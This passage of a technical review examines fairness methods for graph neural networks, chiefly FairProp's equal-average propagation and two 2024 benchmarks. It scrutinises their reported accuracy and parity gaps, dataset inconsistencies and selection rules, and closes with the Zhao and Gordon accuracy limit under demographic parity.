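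A separate variance term addresses the other half of the bound. It adds λ times the average squared distance of each group's members from their group average to the smoothing objective. In every layer, this moves each person 2λ/n of the way towards that average, where n is the size of the group. For example, if a group of three has scores 0, 1 and 2 and λ is 0.15, the fraction is 0.1, so this term alone changes the scores to 0.1, 1 and 1.9.

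Kariotakis and Konar guarantee convergence only for λ below α/2 times the size of the smallest group, which is 0.15 for that group size. Credit's smaller age group has about 2,700 members, so its limit would be about 135.

### What the convergence result covers

Unlike FMP, whose fairness term is not convex, FairProp has a strongly convex objective. The set of scores with equal group averages is also convex, so there is exactly one best solution. Kariotakis and Konar prove that the layers approach it linearly, meaning each step multiplies the remaining distance by a factor below 1. Without the variance term, that factor is at most 1 − α.

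At α = 0.1, the setting in most of the experiments, ten layers are guaranteed only to reduce the distance to 35% of its starting value, and reducing it to 1% could take 44 layers. The smoothing may therefore be incomplete, but the group averages are still equal because the shift restores them after every layer. The guarantee also takes the MLP's scores as given and doesn't cover how well training finds the MLP's weights.

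### Every layer or only the last

One shift after the last APPNP layer would also make the final averages equal, and it would find the scores with equal averages that are closest to APPNP's output. Kariotakis and Konar argue for a shift after every layer because this instead finds the scores with equal averages that best satisfy the smoothing objective, which takes the edges into account.

For two groups, let Y be APPNP's scores after convergence, and let the vector a have the entry 1/n_A for members of A and −1/n_B for members of B. The two results are

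- single shift: Y − a · (gap in Y) / (aᵀa)
- repeated shift: Y − Q⁻¹a · (gap in Y) / (aᵀQ⁻¹a), with Q = I − (1 − α)Â

Multiplying by Q⁻¹ spreads the correction along the edges. Suppose four people are connected in a line, two from group A followed by two from group B, and the group averages differ by 1. A single shift moves everyone by 0.5. With α = 0.1, the repeated shift moves the two people at the ends by 0.60 and the two in the middle, who each have a neighbour in the other group, by 0.40.

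Kariotakis and Konar object that the smaller group receives most of the correction from a single shift. In their simulated graph of 40 minority and 240 majority nodes, the minority moves by 86% of the gap and the majority by 14%. The repeated shift has much the same effect. If everyone has the same number of edges, its corrections also add up to zero over the whole graph, so each group's average correction is the same as with the single shift. Only the distribution within each group changes, with people who have many neighbours in the other group moving less and people surrounded by their own group moving more. If everyone in a group also has the same mix of neighbours, the two methods give the same scores.

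The idea comes from earlier work on PageRank, which scores each node by how often a random walker who occasionally restarts would visit it. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairRARI*, projected the scores onto a fairness constraint after every PageRank update and proved that this converges at a geometric rate. Projecting at every step instead of once at the end mattered more there. On a network of political books, they required one group to hold 90% of the total score. A single final projection left 37 of the other group's 49 nodes with a score of zero, while projecting at every step left none at zero. PageRank scores can't be negative, so subtracting the same amount from each score sets the low ones to zero. FairProp's scores can be negative. The FairProp paper illustrates the difference between the two procedures on a simulated graph but doesn't compare their accuracy on real data.

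### Node classification

Kariotakis and Konar ran every model 20 times with different random seeds. They report results for FairProp with exact equality and no variance term. The table shows accuracy in percent and the hard demographic parity gap in percentage points, with FairGAT for comparison.

| Dataset | Accuracy, APPNP → FairProp | Gap, APPNP → FairProp | FairGAT accuracy | FairGAT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
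| Credit | 80.9 → 80.8 | 3.5 → 0.4 | 79.4 | 1.2 |
| Recidivism | 67.1 → 66.8 | 18.4 → 3.5 | 67.8 | 15.1 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 0.7 | 69.4 | 2.0 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7 → 67.3 | 6.6 → 0.2 | 68.6 | 2.3 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 5 to 33, and accuracy falls by at most 0.4 points. FairProp's gap varies by only 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, so these reductions are far larger than the noise. APPNP and FairProp use the same MLP, the same ten propagation steps and the same value of α, so comparing them isolates the effect of the shift. The comparison of GMMD with a penalised GCN had no such control. Labelling everyone positive would give about 78% accuracy on Credit, and FairProp scores higher, so it didn't narrow the gap by approving everyone.

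The comparison with other methods is less reliable. FairProp had a smaller gap than all 14 competing fairness methods on all four datasets, except on Credit, where it tied with FairSAD, which confines the sensitive attribute to a separate part of the representation. But Kariotakis and Konar ran the competing methods themselves, and the published settings may not suit their versions of the data. Their Recidivism graph is smaller, they use gender instead of region on Pokec, and their Credit graph has only about a tenth of the usual edges.

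Some results suggest that training failed. FairGNN's accuracy was 54% on Recidivism and Pokec-z and 53% on Pokec-n, although Dai and Wang had reported about 70% on both Pokec graphs. Its accuracy on Recidivism varied by 10 points between runs. Five of the competitors have no results on the Pokec graphs because they ran out of memory or took too long on a machine with an 8 GB graphics card.

FairGAT is 2.2 and 1.3 points more accurate than FairProp on the two Pokec graphs. It is also more accurate than plain APPNP there, so the backbone probably accounts for part of the difference. Kariotakis and Konar built FairProp only on APPNP and leave other architectures to future work.

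### Equal averages, unequal decisions

On Recidivism, a gap of 3.5 points remains even though the groups' average scores are equal, because the groups can still have different shares of nodes above the cut-off.

In the earlier bank example, 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, as would 40 of 100 in group B. Suppose a model predicts repayment perfectly, with a score of 1 for those who would repay and 0 for the rest, and the bank approves anyone above 0.5. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the shift lowers every score in A by 0.1 and raises every score in B by 0.1, which makes both averages 0.5. But the applicants who would repay now have scores of 0.9 in A and 1.1 in B, and the others have −0.1 in A and 0.1 in B, so the bank makes the same decisions as before and the parity gap is still 20 points.

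The shift changes decisions only for people near the cut-off. Models with an accuracy of about 67%, as on the Pokec graphs, probably place many people there, which may explain why equal averages removed nearly all of the gap. A model that separates the two labels more clearly could keep more of the gap. Kariotakis and Konar's theory allows for this, because their classification bound applies to the soft gap, while their results table reports the hard gap.

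The shift also gives different scores to people with the same true label. Before it, everyone who would repay had the same score. Afterwards, those in A have 0.9 and those in B have 1.1, so the score reveals the group. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict between equal overall averages and equal averages within each label is general. If the two groups have equal averages among people with the same label, each group's overall average depends only on its share of positive labels. When those shares differ, the overall averages can be equal only if positive and negative cases also have the same average, and then no linear model can separate them.

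He and colleagues tested this on representations from image models. They made the group averages equal with LEACE and then checked whether a classifier could still recover the sensitive attribute among images with the same label. The classifier could still do so with all four general-purpose models they tried on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs. In chest X-rays, a classifier could still detect which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube.

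FairProp doesn't target equal opportunity, which compares only people whose true label is positive. Kariotakis and Konar report only demographic parity gaps and limit their claims to that measure. They list equal opportunity as future work.

The *LEACE* experiments give some indication of how equal group averages affect the equal opportunity gap. The researchers equalised the average representations of men's and women's biographies and used them to predict each person's profession. The typical equal opportunity gap for a profession, meaning the difference in true positive rates between men and women, fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points, but rose to 15.8 when they fitted a new classifier to the equalised representations. FairProp trains its MLP through the shift, which is closer to the second case, so its parity results don't show how large its equal opportunity gap is.

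### Link prediction

Kariotakis and Konar tested link prediction on three citation networks. The table gives the AUC in percent and the gap between same-group and mixed pairs in percentage points, computed from predicted probabilities. FairWire, by Kose and Shen, adds a penalty based on how the graph's structure creates the gap.

| Method | Cora AUC | Cora gap | Citeseer AUC | Citeseer gap | Pubmed AUC | Pubmed gap |
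|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 90.8 | 3.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 | 95.7 | 8.1 |
| FairProp | 89.7 | 0.3 | 87.5 | 0.2 | 94.2 | 0.3 |
| FairDrop | 92.2 | 2.2 | 90.0 | 1.5 | 96.7 | 6.0 |
| FairAdj | 91.5 | 1.9 | 88.8 | 1.3 | 96.9 | 5.0 |
| EDITS | 90.5 | 0.9 | 87.9 | 0.8 | 96.6 | 2.8 |
| FairWire | 81.1 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 0.1 |

FairProp nearly closes the fairness gap but loses 1.0 to 1.5 points of AUC. FairDrop and FairAdj have a higher AUC than APPNP but keep most of the gap. FairWire closes the gap but loses 4 to 10 points of AUC.

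Kariotakis and Konar point out that FairProp has the smallest gap among methods that keep at least 98% of APPNP's AUC. FairProp keeps between 98.4% and 98.9%, so it would miss a 99% threshold on all three datasets, and EDITS would then have the smallest gap on each. Whether the remaining gap of 0.8 to 2.8 points matters more than a point of AUC depends on the application.

The gaps are also much smaller than in earlier work. Spinelli and colleagues reported 53 points for FairDrop on Cora, against 2.2 here. The groups differ, since Kariotakis and Konar split the papers arbitrarily, by whether their subject category has an odd or even number. They also define the gap over pairs drawn uniformly from the whole graph, almost all of which are unlinked. A test set in which half the pairs are real citations would contain far more high-scoring pairs, most of them within a subject.

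Since the link prediction bound includes the spread, Kariotakis and Konar tested whether the variance term could close the rest of the gap. They gradually increased λ beyond the range in which their theorem guarantees convergence. The gap fell to zero only at high values of λ, and by then the AUC had collapsed. A link predictor has to tell nodes apart, but a strong variance term moves them all towards a single point. The term seemed promising because reducing the spread always lowers the bound, but it failed because a large spread causes no gap if the two groups' scores have the same distribution.

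### Regression

The table shows the mean absolute error and the largest difference between two groups' average predictions.

| Dataset | Error, APPNP → FairProp | Difference, APPNP → FairProp | FnRGNN error | FnRGNN difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.404 → 0.481 | 0.089 → 0.000 | 0.521 | 0.022 |
| Pokec-z | 0.199 → 0.200 | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.249 | 0.004 |
| Pokec-n | 0.199 → 0.199 | 0.152 → 0.000 | 0.239 | 0.020 |

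On the Pokec graphs, where the target is how complete a user's profile is, the difference disappears with almost no loss of accuracy. On German Credit, where the target is a credit score, the error rises by 19%, and nine of the 13 competing methods have a lower error than FairProp. EDITS, for example, has an error of 0.414 and a difference of 0.024, so a method can remove most of the difference with a much smaller increase in error.

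The zeros follow from the design, because the shift equalises the group averages over all the nodes it covers. A smaller test set drawn from those nodes would normally still show some difference by chance. If predictions within each group had a standard deviation of 0.2, a test set of 250 German clients would typically show a difference of about 0.02. The difference of 0.000 in all 20 runs therefore suggests that Kariotakis and Konar measured it on the same people whose averages the layer had equalised.

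The metric also favours a method that matches averages, as Park and Lim's tests of FnRGNN illustrated. Kariotakis and Konar don't measure the distance between the groups' whole distributions, so their table can't show whether FairProp's predictions differ between groups in other ways, such as how spread out they are.

Kariotakis and Konar varied the tolerance δ on the three tasks and found that accuracy and the gap barely changed until δ reached about 0.01. Above that, the gap grew while accuracy mostly stayed the same, so a tolerance usually doesn't help. On German Credit, however, the error fell from 0.481 to 0.448, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost relative to APPNP, which had an error of 0.404.

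## Two independent benchmarks, and what they leave out

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against others. Two papers from 2024 instead compared only existing methods, each under one protocol. Qian and colleagues ran an MLP, a GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY on the six usual datasets and seven new ones. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on seven datasets with a single software library. Both teams have ties to methods they tested. Suhang Wang, who worked on the first benchmark, is one of the two inventors of FairGNN. Yushun Dong, who led the second, helped to develop four of its ten methods: EDITS, FairVGNN, REDRESS and GUIDE.

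### Where an MLP beats the graph

Qian and colleagues' GCN was less fair than their MLP on every commonly used dataset except NBA. On Bail it was also less accurate, at 84.49% against 88.13%. The table gives accuracy and then the fairness gap for all six datasets, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.36, gap 7.25 | 71.52, gap 36.67 | 69.84, gap 1.78 | 70.40, gap 4.79 |
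| Bail | 88.13, gap 0.76 | 84.49, gap 7.43 | 84.50, gap 7.32 | 77.68, gap 5.04 |
| Credit | 76.91, gap 2.26 | 73.58, gap 11.47 | 73.41, gap 4.41 | 73.54, gap 8.56 |
| Pokec-z | 65.18, gap 2.76 | 69.36, gap 4.76 | 65.97, gap 2.41 | 64.47, gap 3.51 |
| Pokec-n | 67.42, gap 6.57 | 70.15, gap 7.84 | 65.71, gap 5.78 | 65.57, gap 5.66 |
| NBA | 67.32, gap 4.00 | 72.02, gap 2.03 | 70.33, gap 1.85 | 62.44, gap 6.21 |

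Qian and colleagues attribute the weak results on German, Bail and Credit to edges built from feature similarity, which add little to the features themselves. Averaging over neighbours can also do harm by obscuring what distinguishes one person from another. A defendant in Bail has about 33 neighbours, so a GCN layer gives the defendant's own features roughly one thirty-fourth of the weight.

We can check how much the edges reveal about the label from the shares of each edge type that Qian and colleagues list. On German, 59% of edges join people with the same label, compared with the 58% expected if people linked without regard to it, so the edges are almost useless for predicting credit risk. The same comparison gives 74% against 66% on Credit, and 78% against 53% on Bail. The Bail edges are therefore informative, but the features used to build them predict the label better.

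The edge shares may also explain why the GCN's gap on Bail is wide even though the edges hardly favour either race. Among defendants with a positive label, 70% of the links in one racial group lead to other positives, against 64% in the other. A GCN therefore has weaker evidence for positives in the second group and probably misses more of them. The true shares of positive labels are 41% and 34%, a difference about the size of the GCN's gap.

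Qian and colleagues conclude that all six graphs lack useful structure, but in their own table the GCN is 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP on the two Pokec graphs and NBA. Their other objection to these three graphs is stronger. The GCN's fairness gap is at most 2 points larger than the MLP's, and on NBA it is smaller, so a fairness method has little to correct. They also object that merging many original labels into two classes oversimplifies the prediction task.

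### Choosing the epoch

A model changes with every epoch (one pass through the training data), and researchers use validation data to decide which epoch to report. An ordinary classifier has an obvious criterion, accuracy. A fair classifier has two aims, and Qian and colleagues found three rules in use:

- Discard epochs whose accuracy or AUC falls below preset thresholds, then take the fairest of the rest. The FairGNN code does this.
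- Take the epoch with the lowest validation loss. The NIFTY code does this.
- Take the epoch with the highest validation AUC. The inventors of NIFTY did this when they re-ran FairGNN.

The NIFTY paper judged its own method and FairGNN by different rules, and neither rule took fairness into account. To measure the effect of the choice of rule, Qian and colleagues applied all three rules to NIFTY on German. Their numbers for this comparison differ between the main text and the appendix.

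| Rule | Accuracy, main text | Gap, main text | Accuracy, appendix | Gap, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest above thresholds | 69.20 | 2.58 | 70.00 | 1.67 |
| Lowest loss | 69.20 | 8.16 | 71.20 | 1.09 |
| Highest AUC | 61.60 | 5.55 | 65.60 | 6.86 |

In the main text, switching from the fairness rule to the loss rule raises the gap from 2.58 to 8.16 points at the same accuracy, but in the appendix the loss rule gives the smallest gap of the three. The rule clearly matters, but chance matters about as much on the German dataset. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests a test set of 250 people, with probably about 78 in the smaller group. Changing one decision in that group moves the gap by 1.3 points, so four or five people could account for the difference between the two rules in the main text.

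The choice of rule also matters on larger graphs. On Credit, NIFTY had an accuracy of 74.2% and a gap of 8.8 points under the loss rule, and an accuracy of 60.4% and a gap of 13.3 points under the AUC rule. But on Pokec-z, FairGNN's gap stayed between 0.8 and 1.3 points under every rule.

In the oddest case, FairGNN on NBA, the epoch with the highest AUC had an accuracy of 47.89%, an F1 of zero and a gap of zero, which means the model labelled every player negative. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank players well even if all its scores fall below the cut-off.

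Qian and colleagues propose their own rule for choosing an epoch. It considers epochs whose accuracy, AUC and F1 are all at least a set percentage of the best values seen, and picks the one with the lowest sum of parity gap and equal opportunity gap. The percentage starts at 95 and drops to 90 in steps. As printed, however, the search carries its best result from one step to the next, so an epoch that qualifies only at 90% replaces any less fair epoch that qualified at 95%. In effect the threshold is 90%, so if the best validation accuracy is 85%, an epoch with 76.5% still meets the accuracy requirement.

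### Four runs out of five

This rule has a serious side effect on Credit, where it can select a model that labels every client positive. Such a model has an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 of 87.6, which easily pass the thresholds for those metrics. It also passes the AUC threshold if its scores still rank clients reasonably well. Both of its fairness gaps are exactly zero, so no other epoch can beat it.

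The printed results show that this almost certainly happened to the MLP. If a gap is zero in four runs and x in the fifth, its average is x/5 and its standard deviation is twice the average. Qian and colleagues report a parity gap of 2.26 ± 4.51 and an equal opportunity gap of 1.78 ± 3.56, and both fit this pattern almost exactly. The accuracy of 76.91 ± 1.94 fits four runs at 77.9% and one at 73.0%, and the F1 score fits in the same way.

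The one run in which the MLP distinguished between clients would then have had a parity gap of about 11.3 points, compared with the GCN's average of 11.5, at about the same accuracy. A single run is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that the MLP is fairer than the GCN on Credit. The MLP's advantage on Bail doesn't have this problem, because its standard deviations there are small and it is far more accurate than a model that always gives the same answer.

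### Datasets designed to be harder

Qian and colleagues wanted graphs whose edges help prediction and also widen the gap, so that an MLP would lose accuracy and an ordinary GNN would be unfair. They generated two datasets from scratch, of which Syn-1 is the simpler:

1. Assign each of 5,000 nodes to one of four equally likely combinations of group (0 or 1) and label (negative or positive).
2. Draw half of the node's 48 features from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the label, and the other half from one whose centre depends on the group.
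3. Draw an edge between each pair of nodes with a probability that depends on both nodes' combinations.

The probability of an edge is 0.008 between two negatives in group 0, 0.006 between two positives in group 1, 0.004 between other nodes that share both group and label, and 0.001 or 0.002 between the rest. A negative in group 0 therefore has about ten neighbours with its own group and label, while a negative in group 1 has about five. The GCN classified 95% of the negatives in group 0 correctly but only 79% of those in group 1. The extra false positives raise group 1's share of positive predictions.

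Syn-2 works the same way, except that 56% of one group and 44% of the other have a positive label. Qian and colleagues made the "New" versions of German, Bail and Credit by adding and removing edges of chosen types. Occupation is a real network of 6,951 Twitter users in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In the seventh dataset, Sport, race and the label nearly coincide. The table again shows accuracy and the gap.

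| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.84, gap 1.76 | 86.96, gap 10.97 | 85.06, gap 1.77 | 80.22, gap 15.77 |
| Syn-2 | 71.04, gap 10.52 | 78.98, gap 22.04 | 74.74, gap 1.17 | 73.06, gap 31.87 |
| New German | 71.36, gap 7.25 | 82.08, gap 24.52 | 77.52, gap 18.85 | 74.40, gap 4.33 |
| New Bail | 88.13, gap 0.76 | 92.21, gap 9.99 | 91.61, gap 9.25 | 80.51, gap 5.40 |
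| New Credit | 76.91, gap 2.26 | 82.61, gap 16.86 | 79.02, gap 6.76 | 75.73, gap 6.85 |
| Occupation | 78.59, gap 21.43 | 81.70, gap 25.24 | 80.92, gap 22.75 | 78.09, gap 20.89 |

On Syn-1, FairGNN removed nearly all of the gap and kept three quarters of the accuracy that the GCN had gained over the MLP. This is the clearest success for any fairness method in either benchmark. But the design of Syn-1 suits FairGNN. Group information is confined to 24 features, separate from the 24 that depend on the label, so a network can drop one set and keep the other. In real data, a feature such as income usually reflects both group and label.

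NIFTY widened the gap on both synthetic datasets. This may be partly because their feature columns only correlate with the group and none records it directly, so flipping the recorded attribute leaves them unchanged. The order reverses on New German, where the gap is 4.3 points for NIFTY and 18.9 for FairGNN.

The edited graphs leak test labels, a weakness that Qian and colleagues don't discuss. They made New Credit by deleting edges between clients of the same age group with different labels. They report deleting 30,000 edges, but the edge counts before and after differ by 300,000, or about nine tenths of all edges of that type. The editing therefore used the labels of nearly everyone, including the people in the test set, and a GNN can infer those labels from the remaining edges. The GCN's AUC rose from 67.6 on Credit to 91.5 on New Credit. These graphs can show how a method behaves when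 edges are very informative, but a bank could never build one, because it would need to know in advance who will default.

### Ten methods in one library

Dong and colleagues used their own library, PyGDebias. They included Pokec-z, Pokec-n, German, Credit and Recidivism, though several of these graphs have different edge counts from the usual versions. They added two co-authorship graphs from the academic database AMiner, with 39,424 researchers in AMiner-S and 129,726 in AMiner-L. The task on these two graphs is to predict a researcher's field, and the sensitive attribute is the continent of the researcher's institution.

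Seven of the ten methods target group fairness. FairWalk and CrossWalk are variants of DeepWalk, which ignores node features. FairWalk balances the groups when a random walk chooses its next step, and CrossWalk steers walks across group boundaries. The other five, all based on GNNs, are FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS, FairEdit and FairVGNN. The table shows accuracy and the parity gap, averaged over three runs, on four of the seven datasets.

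| Method | Pokec-n | German | Recidivism | AMiner-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.12, gap 14.7 | 66.94, gap 32.4 | 86.68, gap 8.54 | 91.21, gap 6.75 |
| DeepWalk | 63.58, gap 5.90 | 62.52, gap 10.4 | 90.14, gap 6.50 | 88.54, gap 6.41 |
| FairWalk | 61.08, gap 0.29 | 68.70, gap 3.36 | 75.32, gap 4.67 | 96.18, gap 4.28 |
| CrossWalk | 61.58, gap 0.21 | 63.85, gap 0.35 | 88.05, gap 5.14 | 96.21, gap 5.60 |
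| FairGNN | 66.80, gap 8.11 | 67.32, gap 14.2 | 90.77, gap 7.48 | out of memory |
| NIFTY | 68.26, gap 2.42 | 64.13, gap 0.26 | 86.49, gap 7.88 | 91.92, gap 5.86 |
| EDITS | out of memory | 62.25, gap 0.18 | 90.99, gap 7.36 | out of memory |
| FairEdit | out of memory | 65.93, gap 3.15 | 83.86, gap 7.39 | out of memory |
| FairVGNN | 68.09, gap 5.31 | 70.10, gap 3.13 | 85.69, gap 6.54 | out of memory |

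FairWalk or CrossWalk had the smallest gap on five of the seven datasets, while EDITS had the smallest on German and FairEdit on Credit. The two random-walk methods were usually less accurate. On Pokec-n they were about 7 points less accurate than the GCN, but on AMiner-L they were the most accurate methods by 4 points.

Dong and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the missing features, since a model that never sees the features can't pick up bias from them. That can only be part of the explanation, because DeepWalk ignores the features too and has a gap of about 6 points on most datasets. A simpler reason on German is that CrossWalk's predictions are almost unrelated to credit risk. Its AUC there is 51.4, where guessing gives 50, so its small gap is not an achievement. This fits the edge counts, which show that German's edges are almost unrelated to the label. Recidivism's edges are informative,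 since DeepWalk reaches 90% accuracy from them alone, more than the GCN.

EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on both Pokec graphs and both AMiner graphs. For Pokec-z, the matrix that EDITS learns has 4.6 billion entries, or about 18 gigabytes at the usual 32-bit precision, before training makes working copies. The appendix lists a graphics card with 48 gigabytes. The limit depends on the machine. FairVGNN finished both Pokec graphs in this benchmark but ran out of memory or time on the 8-gigabyte card that Kariotakis and Konar used. EDITS was also the slowest of the group-fairness methods on Credit. FairWalk and CrossWalk took longer than most GNN-based methods but only a little longer than DeepWalk.

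The other three methods, InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE, target individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions, rather than equal rates between groups. Their effect on the parity gap was inconsistent. InFoRM cut the GCN's gap on Pokec-z from 10.2 to 4.7 points but lowered accuracy by 4 points. On German, all three methods widened the gap.

Dong and colleagues recommend FairWalk and CrossWalk for practitioners who care mostly about the group gaps, and FairVGNN, EDITS, FairEdit and NIFTY for those who want to balance fairness and accuracy. The evidence for EDITS and FairEdit comes only from German, Credit and Recidivism, the three graphs whose edges repeat information in the features.

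### Doubts about the numbers

Some of the standard deviations in this benchmark are impossible. FairWalk's gap on Pokec-z averages 0.60 points over three runs. Because gaps are never negative, their standard deviation can't exceed 1.04, but the table lists 1.89. For CrossWalk on Pokec-n the limit is 0.36 and the table lists 1.63. EDITS on German has the same problem. A likely cause is that the averaging kept the sign of each gap, so that a run favouring one group cancelled a run favouring the other. If so, the typical gap in these three cases would be 1.3 to 1.6 points instead of 0.2 to 0.6. It would still be much smaller than the GCN's, but the ranking among the fairest methods would be uncertain.

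The AUC figures raise a similar doubt. On Pokec-z, where the two labels are about equally common, a model with 66% accuracy would normally have an AUC of around 72. Qian and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.5 and an AUC of 70.5 for NIFTY on that graph, which fits. Dong and colleagues report 63.4 and 62.6. The AUC would come out that low if their library computed it from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. The same pattern appears for the GCN and the random-walk methods but not for FairVGNN. If the library treats methods differently, its AUC ranking favours some of them. That would weaken their inference that fairness need not reduce utility, which rests on the plain GCN not ranking first in AUC.

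Their tuning rule, which chose each method's settings by the lowest loss on the validation nodes, may also have held back the fairness methods. If a model has a cross-entropy of 0.50 without a fairness penalty and 0.52 with a penalty that adds 0.10 to the loss, the rule picks the model without the penalty, whether or not the loss includes the penalty term. Such a rule tends to select the weakest fairness setting in the grid, so the methods may be able to achieve smaller gaps than the table shows.

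### One name, several datasets

Results from different papers often come from different experiments. On the Bail dataset, also called Recidivism, the plain GCN has an accuracy of 84.5% and a gap of 7.4 points in the benchmark by Qian and colleagues, 84.6% and 7.4 points in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, and 86.7% and 8.5 points in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues. In the FairProp paper, the plain APPNP has an accuracy of 67.1% and a gap of 18.4 points.

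Every method that appears in both sources shows the same shift, so the backbone doesn't explain it. The table compares Dong and colleagues' runs on 18,876 defendants with Kariotakis and Konar's runs on 6,172.

| Method | 18,876 defendants | 6,172 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | 90.8, gap 7.5 | 54.0, gap 10.8 |
| NIFTY | 86.5, gap 7.9 | 68.1, gap 19.8 |
| EDITS | 91.0, gap 7.4 | 65.8, gap 19.1 |
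| FairEdit | 83.9, gap 7.4 | 68.1, gap 19.2 |
| FairVGNN | 85.7, gap 6.5 | 65.5, gap 19.5 |
| FairWalk | 75.3, gap 4.7 | 60.8, gap 14.0 |
| CrossWalk | 88.1, gap 5.1 | 60.6, gap 16.1 |

The cause is the data. Kariotakis and Konar's data has fewer defendants and features, and its label is reoffending, while both benchmarks predict bail. Their graph has 30,860 edges, exactly five per person, and their Credit graph also has exactly five, which suggests that they built new graphs by linking each person to five others. They cite the usual sources for Recidivism, but their 6,172 defendants match the number left after the standard filtering of the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica collected in Florida to study a risk score used by courts. They probably used the COMPAS data under the name Recidivism.

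Credit also varies, with 1,421,858 edges in the benchmark by Qian and colleagues, 200,526 in the one by Dong and colleagues, and 150,000 in the FairProp paper. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* wrongly lists Credit with 3,327 nodes and Bail with 19,717, which are the node counts of the citation networks Citeseer and Pubmed.

Even on the usual Bail data, results for the same method vary widely between papers. NIFTY had an accuracy of 74.2% and a gap of 2.4 points in the GMMD paper, 77.7% and 5.0 points in Qian and colleagues' experiments, and 86.5% and 7.9 points in Dong and colleagues'. The gap grows with accuracy, as it would if the three teams had picked different points on one trade-off curve. A GAT reached 95.6% accuracy in Kose and Shen's tests and 83.7% in the GMMD paper, perhaps because of how much of the data each team used for training. On Credit, FairGNN's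 gap was 12.6 points in the GMMD paper, 4.4 in Qian and colleagues' experiments, and 2.5 in Dong and colleagues', where its AUC was only 56.7.

### Methods that neither benchmark tested

Neither benchmark includes FMP or GMMD, although both methods had appeared by 2023 and Dong and colleagues cite FMP. FairProp appeared two years after the benchmarks. Neither team tested the simplest method in the field, a plain parity or MMD penalty on the GNN's output. The benchmarks cover adversaries, flip tests, feature masking, edited graphs and random walks, but they offer no evidence on whether to put a fairness term in the loss or in the propagation step.

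That comparison rests on experiments by people who had designed one of the methods compared (FMP, GMMD or FairProp). The broadest of these experiments, by Kariotakis and Konar, did not include GMMD or a penalty on their own APPNP backbone.

Kariotakis and Konar's 2026 runs also show that a benchmark's ranking may not carry over to other data. On Pokec-z, Dong and colleagues used region as the sensitive attribute and found that FairWalk cut the gap from 10.4 points to 0.6. Kariotakis and Konar used gender and measured a gap of 4.3 points for FairWalk and 5.2 for plain APPNP, a difference well within the variation between FairWalk's runs.

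## What parity must cost, and what each method needs to know

Differences in data, tuning and selection rules explain much of the disagreement between papers. But one part of the trade-off between accuracy and parity follows from the labels alone. If the two groups have different shares of positive labels, any model that gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate must misclassify some people.

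### A limit on every method

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out how many. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive, and its error rate is the share whom the model mislabels. For any classifier and any two groups A and B,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates − parity gap

The proof has three steps:

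1. Within a group, the share predicted positive differs from the base rate only because of mistakes. False positives raise it and false negatives lower it, so the difference is at most the group's error rate.
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two base rates is at most the sum of three distances: from A's base rate to A's predicted rate, from there to B's predicted rate, and from there to B's base rate.
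3. The middle distance is the parity gap, and step 1 limits each of the others to one group's error rate. Moving the parity gap to the other side gives the result.

In the earlier bank example, 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay. With no parity gap, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%. A bank that knew exactly who would repay could reach this limit by approving 50 people from each group, rejecting 10 in A who would repay and approving 10 in B who would not. Approving 60 from each group also produces 20 mistakes, all of them bad loans in B.

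The proof uses only labels and decisions, so the limit is the same for a penalty, an edited graph or a corrected propagation step. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for representations, which replaces the parity gap with the total variation distance between the groups' representations (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event). If an adversary like FairGNN's made the two distributions identical, this distance would be zero, and the groups' error rates would sum to at least the difference in base rates.

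The same argument works for regression. If a model's average prediction is equal in both groups, the two groups' mean absolute errors must add up to at least the difference between their true averages.

These errors are measured against the recorded labels. If 50% of each group would really repay but biased records show 60% and 40%, a model that is right about everyone still has recorded error rates that add up to at least 20% across the two groups. In that case, the apparent loss of accuracy from parity is only disagreement with a biased record.

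### Where the limit matters

The limit applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, but papers report overall accuracy, which depends on group sizes. Overall accuracy is highest when all the unavoidable mistakes fall in the smaller group. With no parity gap, the overall error rate is therefore at least the smaller group's share of the population times the difference in base rates, and accuracy is at most 1 minus that product.

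The table applies this formula to the group and label counts that Qian and colleagues list, and compares the result with the accuracy of their GCN. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Base rates | Highest accuracy with no gap | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 72 and 65 | 97.7 | 71.5 |
| Bail | 41 and 34 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| Credit | 78 and 73 | 99.5 | 73.6 |
| Syn-2 | 56 and 45 | 94.2 | 79.0 |
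| Occupation | 49 and 16 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| Sport | 92 and 7 | 57.5 | 95.2 |

On German, Bail and Credit, the theorem's limit on accuracy is far above what any model achieves, so the theorem doesn't force a fairness method to lose accuracy. Poor information about individuals keeps accuracy below the limit.

The Sport dataset is the opposite case. It covers 3,508 basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute and the sport they play as the label. Among the white players, 92% play baseball, compared with 7% of the Black players. With a parity gap of 5 points, the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least 80.5%, an average of about 40% per group. The groups are almost equal in size, so accuracy could not exceed about 60%, and giving every player the same label is already 50% accurate.

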